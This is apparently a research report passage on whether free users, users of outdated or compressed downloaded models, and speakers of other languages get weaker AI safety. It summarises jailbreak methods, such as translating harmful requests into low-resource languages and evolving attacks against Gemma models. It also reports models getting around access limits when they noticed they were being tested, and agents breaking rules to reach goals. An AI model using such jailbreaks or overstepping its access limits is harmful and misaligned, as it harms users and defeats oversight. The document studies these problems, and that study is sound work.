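The October models refuse less, according to 华尔街见闻. They also resisted attackers better than GPT-5.6 Sol when the attackers changed tactics over several messages. In this test, OpenAI gives the attacker a number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. A model that withstands 95% of single attempts would withstand ten in a row only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if the attempts were independent. Both GPT-6 models beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts, so on this measure free users in October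 had a more resistant model than subscribers did in August. The October versions may have been slightly weaker than the September ones, but the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap.

A related test measured how often the models resisted user messages written to override the app operator's instructions. Sol resisted 99.99% of the time and Luna 99.79%. Luna's failure rate is 21 times as high, but the gap is small in absolute terms, since Luna failed only about once in 480 attempts.

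Luna did better when OpenAI tested whether the models respect limits on their access during a task. Sol got around the limits in 28% of cases and Luna in 15.9%. But the models often noticed they were being tested and took that as a reason to ignore the limits, so OpenAI doubts how well the result predicts their behaviour in real work.

### Teenagers and emotional reliance in October

The October update sharply lowered scores for users under 18 on one test, emotional reliance. The test covers replies that encourage a teenager to depend on the assistant, for example by presenting it as a replacement for friends. On these difficult cases, Luna's pass rate fell from 92.7% to 73.4% and Sol's from 92.1% to 77.0%.

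Luna, the model teenagers got with free accounts, ended up with the lower score, although it had been slightly ahead in August. Both models' scores fell by 15 to 19 points, much more than the 3.6-point gap between them, so a parent who bought a subscription in October would have avoided little of the problem.

In *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the update, OpenAI offers two explanations. One is that the test is oversensitive to nicknames. If the new models use nicknames more often, they could fail more cases without encouraging anyone to depend on them. The other is that the scores leave out a classifier for teenagers that runs in the product.

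The nickname explanation could account for the fall, and rescoring the same replies with nicknames ignored would show how much of it remains. The missing classifier is a weaker explanation. The classifier may well protect teenagers from some of the bad replies, but OpenAI's August tests also left out system-level safeguards, so its absence probably doesn't explain the drop in score between August and October. If it runs only on accounts that OpenAI believes belong to minors, it also wouldn't protect a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult.

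The new models scored lower on emotional reliance, and 华尔街见闻 reports that they also did worse on some tests of self-harm, gore and sexual content. Fewer refusals may have contributed, since a model that refuses less often has more opportunities to say something harmful.

In *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Bonifacic (2026) reported on 8 October that the American organisation Common Sense Media had tested the teenage version of ChatGPT extensively and found failures in five key areas. Free users began to receive GPT-6 Luna that day, so the organisation probably did most of its testing on an earlier model. The finding is a reason to worry about teenagers who use ChatGPT, but it is not evidence that those with free accounts are worse off than those with paid ones.

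The October scores may already be out of date for free users, because OpenAI's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, lists a further update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. The next major release, in November, covered only Astra and Sol, and its benefits for paying customers were mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed what both models refuse in high-risk areas after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. He considers the problem only partly fixed.

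### Protection around the model

Many of ChatGPT's protections depend on who the user is or what she asks, rather than what she pays. OpenAI limits sensitive content for users it believes are under 18, reminds them to take breaks and gives their parents tools to manage the account. It describes these as protections for teenagers in general, not for subscribers. The filter against graphic erotic content is also based on the content rather than the user's plan.

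OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts Sol, Luna and the middle version, Terra, in the company's High risk category for both biological and computer attacks, with safeguards adapted to what each model can do. OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the new Sol and Luna in August and carried them over to GPT-6 in October. A free user's questions about dangerous viruses therefore pass through safeguards designed for the same risk category as a subscriber's.

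The strongest models get more safeguards. Astra was the first to reach OpenAI's Critical category for computer attacks, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI responded by monitoring Astra for harmful actions of its own whenever it uses tools, such as programs that run code or browse the web. The company says this takes significant computing power. GPT-6.2 Sol reached the same category in November, and OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to both models, which free users did not receive.

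Some of this extra protection exists because Astra can do damage that Luna can't, so not all of it is a benefit that free users lack. But the monitoring also protects Astra's own users, for instance if the model is about to delete their files or make a purchase they never approved. Someone who lets Luna use tools would be less safe if OpenAI monitored Luna less closely, even if Luna is worse at hacking.

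Any difference in protection for people in distress would be more important. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations where the risk of a user hurting himself or someone else becomes clear only from the messages taken together. One example is the user who has found a home for his dog and paid off his debts. Astra was significantly better than earlier models at noticing the signs and calming the situation. OpenAI also tested it with "safety context", a system-level safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Free users can benefit from safety context if OpenAI also uses it with Luna, but they get Astra's better judgement only if Luna has learned it too.

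## Old models and updates that never arrive

When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default models in August 2026, free users got the new one automatically. Someone who runs a downloaded model on her phone keeps the same version until she or her app's developer replaces it. Outdated models are therefore mainly a problem for people who rely on downloaded copies, although newer versions are not always safer.

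### How a fix reaches a phone

A provider can replace a hosted model for all users at once, but it doesn't always. When OpenAI put the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ordinary chats, it left the July versions running in Codex and Work. A company whose app relies on a hosted model may also be able to keep using an older version until the provider withdraws it.

A fix for an open-weight model takes more steps to reach users. The developer publishes new weights, someone compresses them into a format that phones or laptops can run, the app's developer adopts the new build, and the user downloads it. If each step independently succeeded for 70% of users, only about 24% would get the fix (0.7⁴).

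The people who compress a model often have no connection to its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing layer of organisations that compress, retrain and repackage other developers' models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report by Hugging Face, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to the file format that llama.cpp uses, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54. If those figures are right, nearly all of these conversions come from people who have no duty to repeat the work when Qwen changes.

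Downloading an update can itself be an obstacle. Retraining usually changes weights throughout a model, so the user normally has to download the whole file again. For a model with 3 billion weights at 4.5 bits each, the file is about 1.7 GB, which is expensive on a prepaid data plan.

A phone maker that builds a model into the operating system can handle all of these steps itself, but only while it supports the phone. A newer built-in model may also need more memory than an old phone has. Someone who buys a phone second-hand gets fewer years of support than someone who buys it new.

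### Old models in circulation

Sometimes users get no fix because the developer has stopped making them. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reported at the start of 2026 that Meta no longer updated or supported its Llama models, even though they were still by far the most downloaded Western open models.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists lifetime downloads from Hugging Face as of 23 May 2026. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, had 152.4 million, the most of any model with 7 to 9 billion weights. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also from 2024, had 133.8 million, while its successor Qwen3-8B had 63 million. Lifetime totals favour older models, which have had longer to accumulate downloads, but demand for Meta's models has continued. Fortune (2026) cites a Hugging Face count of 227 million downloads of all Meta models, including those outside the Llama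 family, in 2026 by mid-August.

These counts are a poor guide to the number of people affected. Automated software tests download the same file repeatedly, and the counts conflict. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand, who removed unexplained spikes from part of their data, count 476 million for the whole Llama family up to March 2026. Counts for a single year also miss the most outdated copies, because someone who downloaded a model in 2024 and still uses it adds nothing to the figures for 2025 or 2026.

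### What a frozen copy can miss

GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model before August, shows how much an update can change. Because it is hosted, its users received each update automatically. If they had downloaded it instead, many might still have the original version.

OpenAI later ran the same tests on all three versions and on Luna, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for free users. The table gives the share of deliberately difficult cases in which each model's replies stayed within OpenAI's policies.

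| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant at release | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| Eating disorders, users under 18 | 63.7% | 65.7% | 63.5% | 81.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

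On the main self-harm test, the model's failure rate fell from 15.6% at release to 6.3% in June. A copy never updated after release would have failed about 2.5 times as often as the June version, and almost five times as often in the long conversations.

The best time to freeze a copy would have depended on the topic. A June copy would have scored higher than Luna in the long conversations about self-harm but much lower with teenagers who asked about eating disorders. The May version did better than June's on sexual content involving minors.

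### Tests built to break the old model

The jailbreak test in OpenAI's September card also covered older models and seems to show a much larger gap between generations. In the high-risk biological category, GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3% of the attacks, while GPT-5.5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.5, resisted 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%.

OpenAI considers the low scores for the earlier models unsurprising, because it had designed the attacks to break them. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 5% of 1,000 jailbreaks, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester collects the 50 jailbreaks that beat the old model and tries them on both, the old model will resist none of them and the new one will resist about 95%.

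Astra's improvement is still real, because it also did better on the same card's test of severe biological requests, which OpenAI doesn't describe as aimed at older models. GPT-5.5 Thinking handled 95.8% of these requests safely, GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3% and Astra 99.8%. Astra led Sol by 5.5 percentage points on this test, compared with 91.5 on the jailbreaks. Neither result is much evidence of whether an old model is dangerous for its own user, because these refusals protect other people.

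*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) provides a way to measure this kind of distortion. Mitra tested one model from each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma family. For each model, a program started with 400 harmful requests and generated jailbreaks from them, keeping and altering those that worked best. An attack counted as a success if an AI judge decided that the model had complied and its answer was harmful.

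The attacks bred against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, so a tester who used only those attacks would conclude that Gemma 3 failed 14 times as often. But new attacks bred against Gemma 4 succeeded against it 12.3% of the time, which reduces the ratio to less than three. Those newer attacks succeeded at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, so a test that used only them would make the older model look safer.

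### Safety across open-weight generations

Evolving new attacks for each model makes the comparison between model generations fairer. Mitra also sent each model the 400 original requests unaltered. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Attempts | Gemma 1 (7 billion weights) | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Gemma 3 (12 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
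| Jailbreaks bred against the model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Someone who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have got a model easier to misuse. Mitra bred attacks only three times per model, too few for statistical significance, but Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 every time. The size of the gap is less certain, because a larger AI judge confirmed only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels it checked.

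The newest model in this test is also too large for many people to run. At 4.5 bits per weight, the Gemma 3 model needs about 7 GB and the Gemma 4 model needs more than 17 GB. So the result doesn't show whether the small Gemma 4 models that fit on a phone are safer than the small models they replaced.

Across many developers, newer models tend to be safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found a rank correlation of −0.61 between a model's release date and how often it obeyed harmful instructions, where −1 would mean every newer model obeyed less often than every older one. Llama models often obeyed such instructions, even with 70 billion weights. A user with an old Llama model might therefore gain more from switching to another model family than from getting a larger Llama.

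The overall trend does not guarantee that a particular upgrade will be safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether older and newer models from nine product families would break rules to reach a goal, using the same 40 tasks. Misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. In the Qwen family, the larger model improved while the smaller one got worse. The sample is too small to show that developers neglect small models, but it is a reason not to assume that a safer flagship comes with a safer phone-sized version.

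*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used a fixed set of 726 prompts and human ratings to compare two generations of models that handle text and images. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models, and slightly less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Claude was still the safest family and Pixtral the most vulnerable, so the choice of developer could matter more for safety than an update.

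Middle versions of a model can be worse than both the oldest and the newest. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared how often models write working code with how often that code is secure. With 50 attempts per task, the gap for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models widened in the middle version before it narrowed. A comparison of only the first and newest versions would have missed this. Someone with a middle version may therefore have a less secure model than someone with an older one.

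### What a frozen copy avoids

A model that stops receiving updates also avoids any that would make it less safe. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant reported self-harm scores of 93.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 88.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87.8% for GPT-5.5 Instant. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse than the model it replaced in the long conversations about self-harm, with 90.1% against 96.7%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in live trials and was still investigating the discrepancy. The two cards' figures are not comparable, because OpenAI changes its tests over time.

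Updates can also make ordinary health advice less complete. On the main HealthBench test, GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 in September, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its answers were about 45% shorter. OpenAI attributes the lower score to details missing from the shorter answers. The October update then lowered scores on emotional reliance among teenagers. Someone with a frozen copy would have avoided these declines but also missed the updates' improvements.

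A frozen model is also easier to check, because a hosted model can change soon after a clinic has finished testing it. Clinicians rated 150 answers from one build of HelpMum's maternal-health assistant, and their ratings apply for as long as the app keeps that build.

Old models may also be less useful to criminals. On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 hacking targets, Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. But GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are newer than Astra, also succeeded on only one, so a model's age is a poor measure of what it can do. Attackers can also choose a better model, even if poorer users have only old ones on their phones.

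Lower ability is mostly a disadvantage for the woman herself. An older model may help her just as readily as a newer one but give worse advice. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 32.9, GPT-5.5 Instant 38.4 and the August version of Luna 44.1.

### When age matters to the user

An old copy of a model makes its user less safe if a newer version would run on her device and handle her questions better. How much safety she loses depends on what she uses the model for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, without needing a signal. Better training on self-harm would not improve that app, but a crop disease that spread after the model was trained could make it dangerously out of date.

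The danger signs in pregnancy change little from year to year, so a model that recognised them in 2024 should still recognise them now. Advice on medicines changes more often. An app that looks up its answers in a local library, as HelpMum's can, could get new advice by downloading a small amount of text, without new weights.

A text library would help much less with a conversation about suicide, where safety depends on how the model responds to each message. Between its release and June, GPT-5.5 Instant became much safer in such conversations, but a frozen copy would not have improved. Developers of companion apps, where lonely people may talk for hours about their distress, therefore have more reason to replace an old model than developers of a cassava app, provided they first check that the new one handles those conversations better.

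## Languages other than English and stereotyped answers

The same model can protect users differently depending on the language they write in, and this gap would remain even if everyone had the newest full-size model. Compression can widen the gap. In six 4-bit builds, the share of safe answers fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English. However, much of the safety loss recorded in such tests comes from unintelligible text. Stereotyped answers are common even at full precision and hardly more common at 4 bits, but they become much more common in some builds below 3 bits.

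### Why safeguards weaken outside English

Developers train and test models' refusals mainly in English, and many other languages have little text for either purpose. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) defines a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Kiswahili makes up 0.0095% and isiXhosa 0.0007%.

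A model may recognise a harmful request in such a language and still answer it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that researchers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the models' internal state, even in languages where the models seldom refused. The internal signal linked to refusal was present in these languages but weaker. If this means that refusals have smaller margins in Kiswahili than in English, the same rounding error is more likely to reverse them. This is a reason to expect compression to widen the language gap, but the finding doesn't show that compression does so.

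The classifiers around a hosted model can have a similar weakness, because somebody has to train and test them in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), by a group from government AI institutes in Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, compared an AI judge's labels with human ones in ten languages. The labels differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the judge missed. A provider's classifier is a different program, but it could make the same mistake.

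If a model and its safety classifier are both somewhat weaker in a language other than English, the combined effect can be large. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 2% of difficult requests in English and the classifier catches 80% of those answers, so users see harmful answers to 0.4% of requests. In another language, the model gives harmful answers to 4% and the classifier catches only half, so users see them for 2% of requests. Users of that language then see harmful answers five times as often, although the model produces them only twice as often.

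### Translated requests since 2023

Marx and Dunaiski recount that in 2023 Yong and colleagues used a translation program to turn harmful English requests into low-resource languages, and that this got past GPT-4's safeguards about as often as more elaborate jailbreaks did. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in English and other languages, and found more harmful answers in low-resource languages. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.49% of their Kiswahili requests.

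Hosted models have improved since then. Marx and Dunaiski sent 47 well-translated MultiJail requests to seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2 Flash. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences in harmful answers between languages were not statistically significant. With so few requests, one extra harmful answer changes a rate by about 2 percentage points.

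The fall from 83% probably exaggerates the progress. Deng and colleagues also tested translated requests combined with a jailbreak, and a rate that high most likely comes from those tests. Marx and Dunaiski's figures are for translation alone.

Open-weight models still have a safety gap between English and other languages, though it is often moderate. Vij and colleagues tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B on privacy, crime, copyright and jailbreaks, and human annotators judged which answers were acceptable. In every language, both models stayed within about 10% to 15% of their English results. Results were weakest on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers from at least one model were acceptable. A shortage of text can't fully explain this, because Japanese has an enormous amount of text online. English was not always the safest language. On privacy,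 one model scored about 8% lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored about 14% lower.

The choice of model can matter more than the language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages and a tool they could use. When Gemma-4-31B replied without using the tool, between 1.7% and 24.5% of its replies were harmful, depending on the language. The rate was highest in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. Qwen-3.5-27B, which is similar in size, gave no harmful replies in any of the languages when it didn't use the tool. HelpMum's maternal-health app for Nigeria runs a much smaller Gemma 4 model. The Igbo result is a reason to test that model in Igbo, though it doesn't show that the model gives pregnant women bad advice.

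### Small models in Somali

Small models can barely write some languages. For people who rely on these models, this is a more basic problem than translated attacks. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on the same 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. An AI judge labeled each reply as a refusal, compliance or unclear text. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked 74 of the labels and agreed with all of them, then tested the models on 50 harmless Somali requests.

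| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (4-bit) | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B (4-bit) | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (4-bit) | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Aya-23-8B (16-bit) | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |

Most of the missing refusals became text that was incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, so the drop in refusal rates overstates the loss of safety. Harmful compliance rose from zero to 12% for Llama and from zero to 10% for Gemma. It stayed at 4% for Qwen and fell from 17% to 4% for Aya. Of the 30 Somali replies that counted as compliance, only nine were coherent passages in Somali, all from Gemma.

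Gemma was also the best of the four at refusing in Somali and at answering harmless questions. As small models get better at Somali, they may become both more useful and more dangerous, unless their developers also train them to refuse in Somali.

For most Somali speakers, the last column of the table matters more than the refusals. If the pregnant woman with the headache and swollen hands wrote in Somali, and these rates held for her question, Gemma would fail to help her about two times in three, and the other models would almost always fail. Aya also refused 34% of the harmless requests, so it might refuse to answer her when she needed to be told to go to hospital.

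Dahir did not test any model at two levels of precision, so the results don't show whether compression made the Somali answers worse. Aya had the lowest refusal rate in Somali even though it was not compressed, and Somali is not among the 23 languages its developer lists as supported.

### Users with different backgrounds

Even when people write in English, a model may answer them differently depending on clues about who they are. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users who had weak English, had little education or came from outside the United States. They compared each model's answers to the same questions, so neither price nor compression could explain the difference. Providers have since replaced those models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

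An assistant can pick up clues about a user's background from spelling, grammar or earlier messages, even if the user never states it. A woman who left school at twelve could therefore pay for the best model and still get a worse answer than a doctor who asked the same thing. Kempermann and colleagues' ratings for vulnerable users suggest that even an identical answer may be less safe for her.

### Adding and multiplying losses

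Compression could widen the safety gap between English and other languages or leave it the same size. Suppose a full-precision model complies with 5% of harmful requests in English and 10% in another language, and compression raises the English rate to 8%. If compression adds the same 3 percentage points in the other language, that rate rises to 13% and the gap stays at 5 points. If it multiplies both rates by 1.6, the other language's rate rises to 16% and the gap grows to 8 points.

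The gap between the languages stays at 5 points if the effects of compression and language add, but grows to 8 points if they multiply. If they multiply, someone who uses the compressed model in the other language would get harmful answers 3.2 times as often as someone who uses the original in English.

The experiments in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* can test these two patterns. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto ran each of 315 MultiJail requests per language three times on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and on quantized builds of each. An AI judge labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (unintelligible or irrelevant).

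In all six builds made with the 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ, the share of safe answers held up worse in Korean and Arabic than in English. With GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B's share fell by 0.1 points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. With AWQ, it rose by 0.6 points in English but fell by 1.1 in Korean and 3.8 in Arabic. Two 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), lowered the share by at most 3.6 points in any of the languages.

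A model can give fewer safe answers without giving more unsafe ones. In English, GPTQ changed the share of unsafe answers from 6.9% to 6.1% for Gemma, from 16.0% to 19.2% for Llama and from 12.5% to 12.7% for Qwen. For the other two languages, the table compares the measured results with two predictions, one that adds the English change in percentage points and one that multiplies by the English ratio.

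| Model and language | Unsafe, original | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying | Unsafe, GPTQ | Invalid, original → GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 40.8% | 40.1% | 36.5% | 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.1% |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 30.3% | 29.5% | 27.0% | 28.9% | 12.4% → 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 26.3% | 29.5% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 58.1% → 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 21.4% | 24.6% | 25.6% | 15.2% | 46.0% → 68.8% |
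| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 10.5% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 7.9% → 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 11.3% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 7.2% → 13.2% |

Neither pattern fits these results. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers barely changed in English but rose by about 3 points in Korean and Arabic. Both patterns predict more unsafe answers from Llama, but its unsafe answers became rarer in Korean and Arabic because so many more of its answers were invalid. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase in Qwen's unsafe answers and expected Llama to give more unsafe answers rather than more invalid ones.

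If invalid answers also count as failures, Llama's losses fall between the additive and multiplicative patterns. Its failure rate rose from 16.7% to 21.3% in English and from 68.1% to 84.7% in Arabic. Adding the English increase in percentage points to the original Arabic rate would give 72.7%, while multiplying that rate by the same factor as in English would give 86.7%. But multiplication can't be a general rule, because it would put Llama's Korean failure rate at 108%.

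Invalid answers can also distort a safety score. An 8-bit method called SmoothQuant damaged Gemma-7B so badly that it could hardly write a sentence, and at least 98% of its MultiJail answers were invalid in every language. Two English tests that used other classifiers scored attacks on the same build as 100% successful. Those two scores alone would wrongly suggest that the model helped every attacker.

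One possible cause of the wider gap is the sample text that GPTQ and AWQ rely on. If that text is mostly English, these methods will preserve the model's English better than its Korean. Al Hakim and colleagues used each method's original sample text and did not test whether Korean or Arabic samples would help.

Some evidence suggests that compression widens the gap, but it is limited. Llama's share of safe Korean answers fell by 8.4 points, but this could be partly due to chance because the share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at full precision. Qwen's results were steadier. All three models are old, and Korean and Arabic have far more text online than Somali or Igbo. Al Hakim and colleagues also did not test Q4_K_M, the format that held up better in Kadadekar's English tests.

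### Stereotypes in uncompressed models

A stereotype can harm the user directly. For example, an assistant might steer a student towards a less ambitious course because she mentions that her family is poor. Multiple-choice tests of bias catch only some of these stereotypes. In BBQ, a widely used test, the model reads about two people and should choose "unknown" when the text doesn't settle which of them did something. *StereoTales* (2026) points out that Claude Opus scored 99.7% on BBQ, although such models may still write stereotypes when they answer freely.

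*StereoTales* examined free writing by 23 models in ten languages and found different harmful associations in each language, often adapted to the local culture. A developer who removes stereotypes from a model's English answers may therefore leave others in its Turkish answers. A weaker model may also be less consistent between languages. For *MBBQ*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) translated part of BBQ into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and found that the less accurate models' reliance on stereotypes differed significantly by language.

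Models can show less stereotyping in other languages than in English. Al Hakim and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. Full-precision Llama-3.1-8B rated the more stereotyped sentence as more likely 65.1% of the time in English and 56.9% in French, where 50% would mean no preference. Gemma and Qwen were also closer to 50% in French. The models may simply have learned English stereotypes better.

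*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) gives weak evidence that people who use downloaded models see more bias. Sun tested three hosted and three open-weight models on 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. The hosted models chose more evenly between the available options in every language and on every topic (gender, race and religion). The evidence is weak partly because an uneven choice does not necessarily agree with a stereotype. Sun also compared different models rather than two versions of one, so differences in size or training could also explain the result.

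### Stereotypes in compressed models

Ferrara earlier found that about a quarter of compressed models' open answers contained stereotypes, but this finding means little without a full-precision comparison. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) provides one. The study used 320 requests for advice, stories and posts about social groups, 40 in each of eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Two AI models, Claude and Gemini, judged whether each answer endorsed a stereotype. The table gives the shares of stereotyped answers when the tested models answered without reasoning first.

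| Model | Bits per weight | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.2 | 30.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.8 | 31.9% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16 | 31.0% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.9 | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.2 | 33.4% | 23.7% |

Stereotyped answers are a problem, but compression explains little of it in this test, since the original models endorsed stereotypes about as often as the compressed ones. Endorsement appears to rise slightly with compression under Claude's labels, and to rise, fall or barely change under Gemini's, depending on the build.

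Reasoning made a much bigger difference to Qwen. In every build above 4 bits, it endorsed stereotypes in about 17% of answers when it reasoned first, compared with 30% to 32% when it didn't. Gemma improved by less than 2 points with reasoning. If some hosted assistants behave like Qwen, users who don't turn reasoning on may see more stereotypes than users who get it by default.

The language results are less reliable. Qwen's French answers became more stereotyped with heavier compression, by 14 points in a 1-bit version. But Ferrara made 96 such comparisons and would expect about five to look significant by chance. The requests in each language were about a different nationality, so differences between languages could also come from the nationality. No native speakers checked the non-English labels.

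Compression had a clearer effect when Ferrara asked the models to continue 160 English articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen challenged the stereotype, corrected it or declined to continue in 85.6% of its answers, and Gemma did so in 63.4%. These shares changed by −1.1 to +4.4 percentage points in builds with at least 4 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points in builds below 3 bits.

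Part of that loss was repetition rather than prejudice. In 53% of its answers, Qwen's build at 2.3 bits per weight did nothing but repeat the opening. Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that another company trained from Qwen, kept writing and endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, compared with 7.7% for the original. It still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change. For Gemma at 2.2 bits, endorsement rose by 17 points when Claude judged the answers and by 5 when Gemini did.

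Bonsai takes about 3.8 GB, small enough for some phones, while the "4-bit" build of Qwen takes almost 18 GB. Ferrara did not compare Bonsai with a smaller model of the same file size, so a phone owner can't tell from these results whether a small model at 4 bits would be a better choice.

### Individual answers and social groups

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, report larger effects on multiple-choice questions. They gave 12,148 BBQ questions to three models with 4 to 7 billion weights and asked each question five times. The right answer was always "unknown". They then took the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer and counted how many the compressed version answered that way at least once.

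| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

These figures count only changes for the worse. The 3-bit model gave fewer stereotyped answers to questions on which the original had nearly always chosen the stereotype, but the overall share of stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The rise was largest for questions about socioeconomic status, at almost 10 points, so people who can only run a 3-bit build may get a model that is worse at avoiding stereotypes about the poor.

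Ferrara's results don't contradict this. Builds with "3-bit" in their names did well in that study, but they stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight because they kept some parts of the model at higher precision. Rath and Maliakkal used blocks of 64 weights. If each block also stored a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, their 3-bit builds averaged (64 × 3 + 32) ÷ 64 = 3.5 bits per weight. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so the damage may begin in that range. Rath and Maliakkal's smaller models may also have been more fragile.

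At 4 bits and above, average bias can stay about the same even when individual answers change in ways that matter to particular people. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 tests of bias. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the average did not change significantly. Answers the original model was unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, much as unsure refusals are easier to reverse.

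Only 11.4% of the average scores changed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, and those that did were as likely to improve as to get worse. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree. For instance, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization increased stereotyping but reduced toxic language.

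Hua and colleagues found that compression increased bias by up to 18.6% for some social groups and reduced it by up to 14.1% for others. Which groups were affected varied unpredictably between model families, and larger models were not consistently more stable. Suppose a compressed model becomes 10 points more biased against migrants and 10 points less biased against older people. Its average bias on a test with equal numbers of questions about each group would not change, but a migrant who relied on the model would be worse off.

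## Testing and repairing the version people run, and whose duty it is

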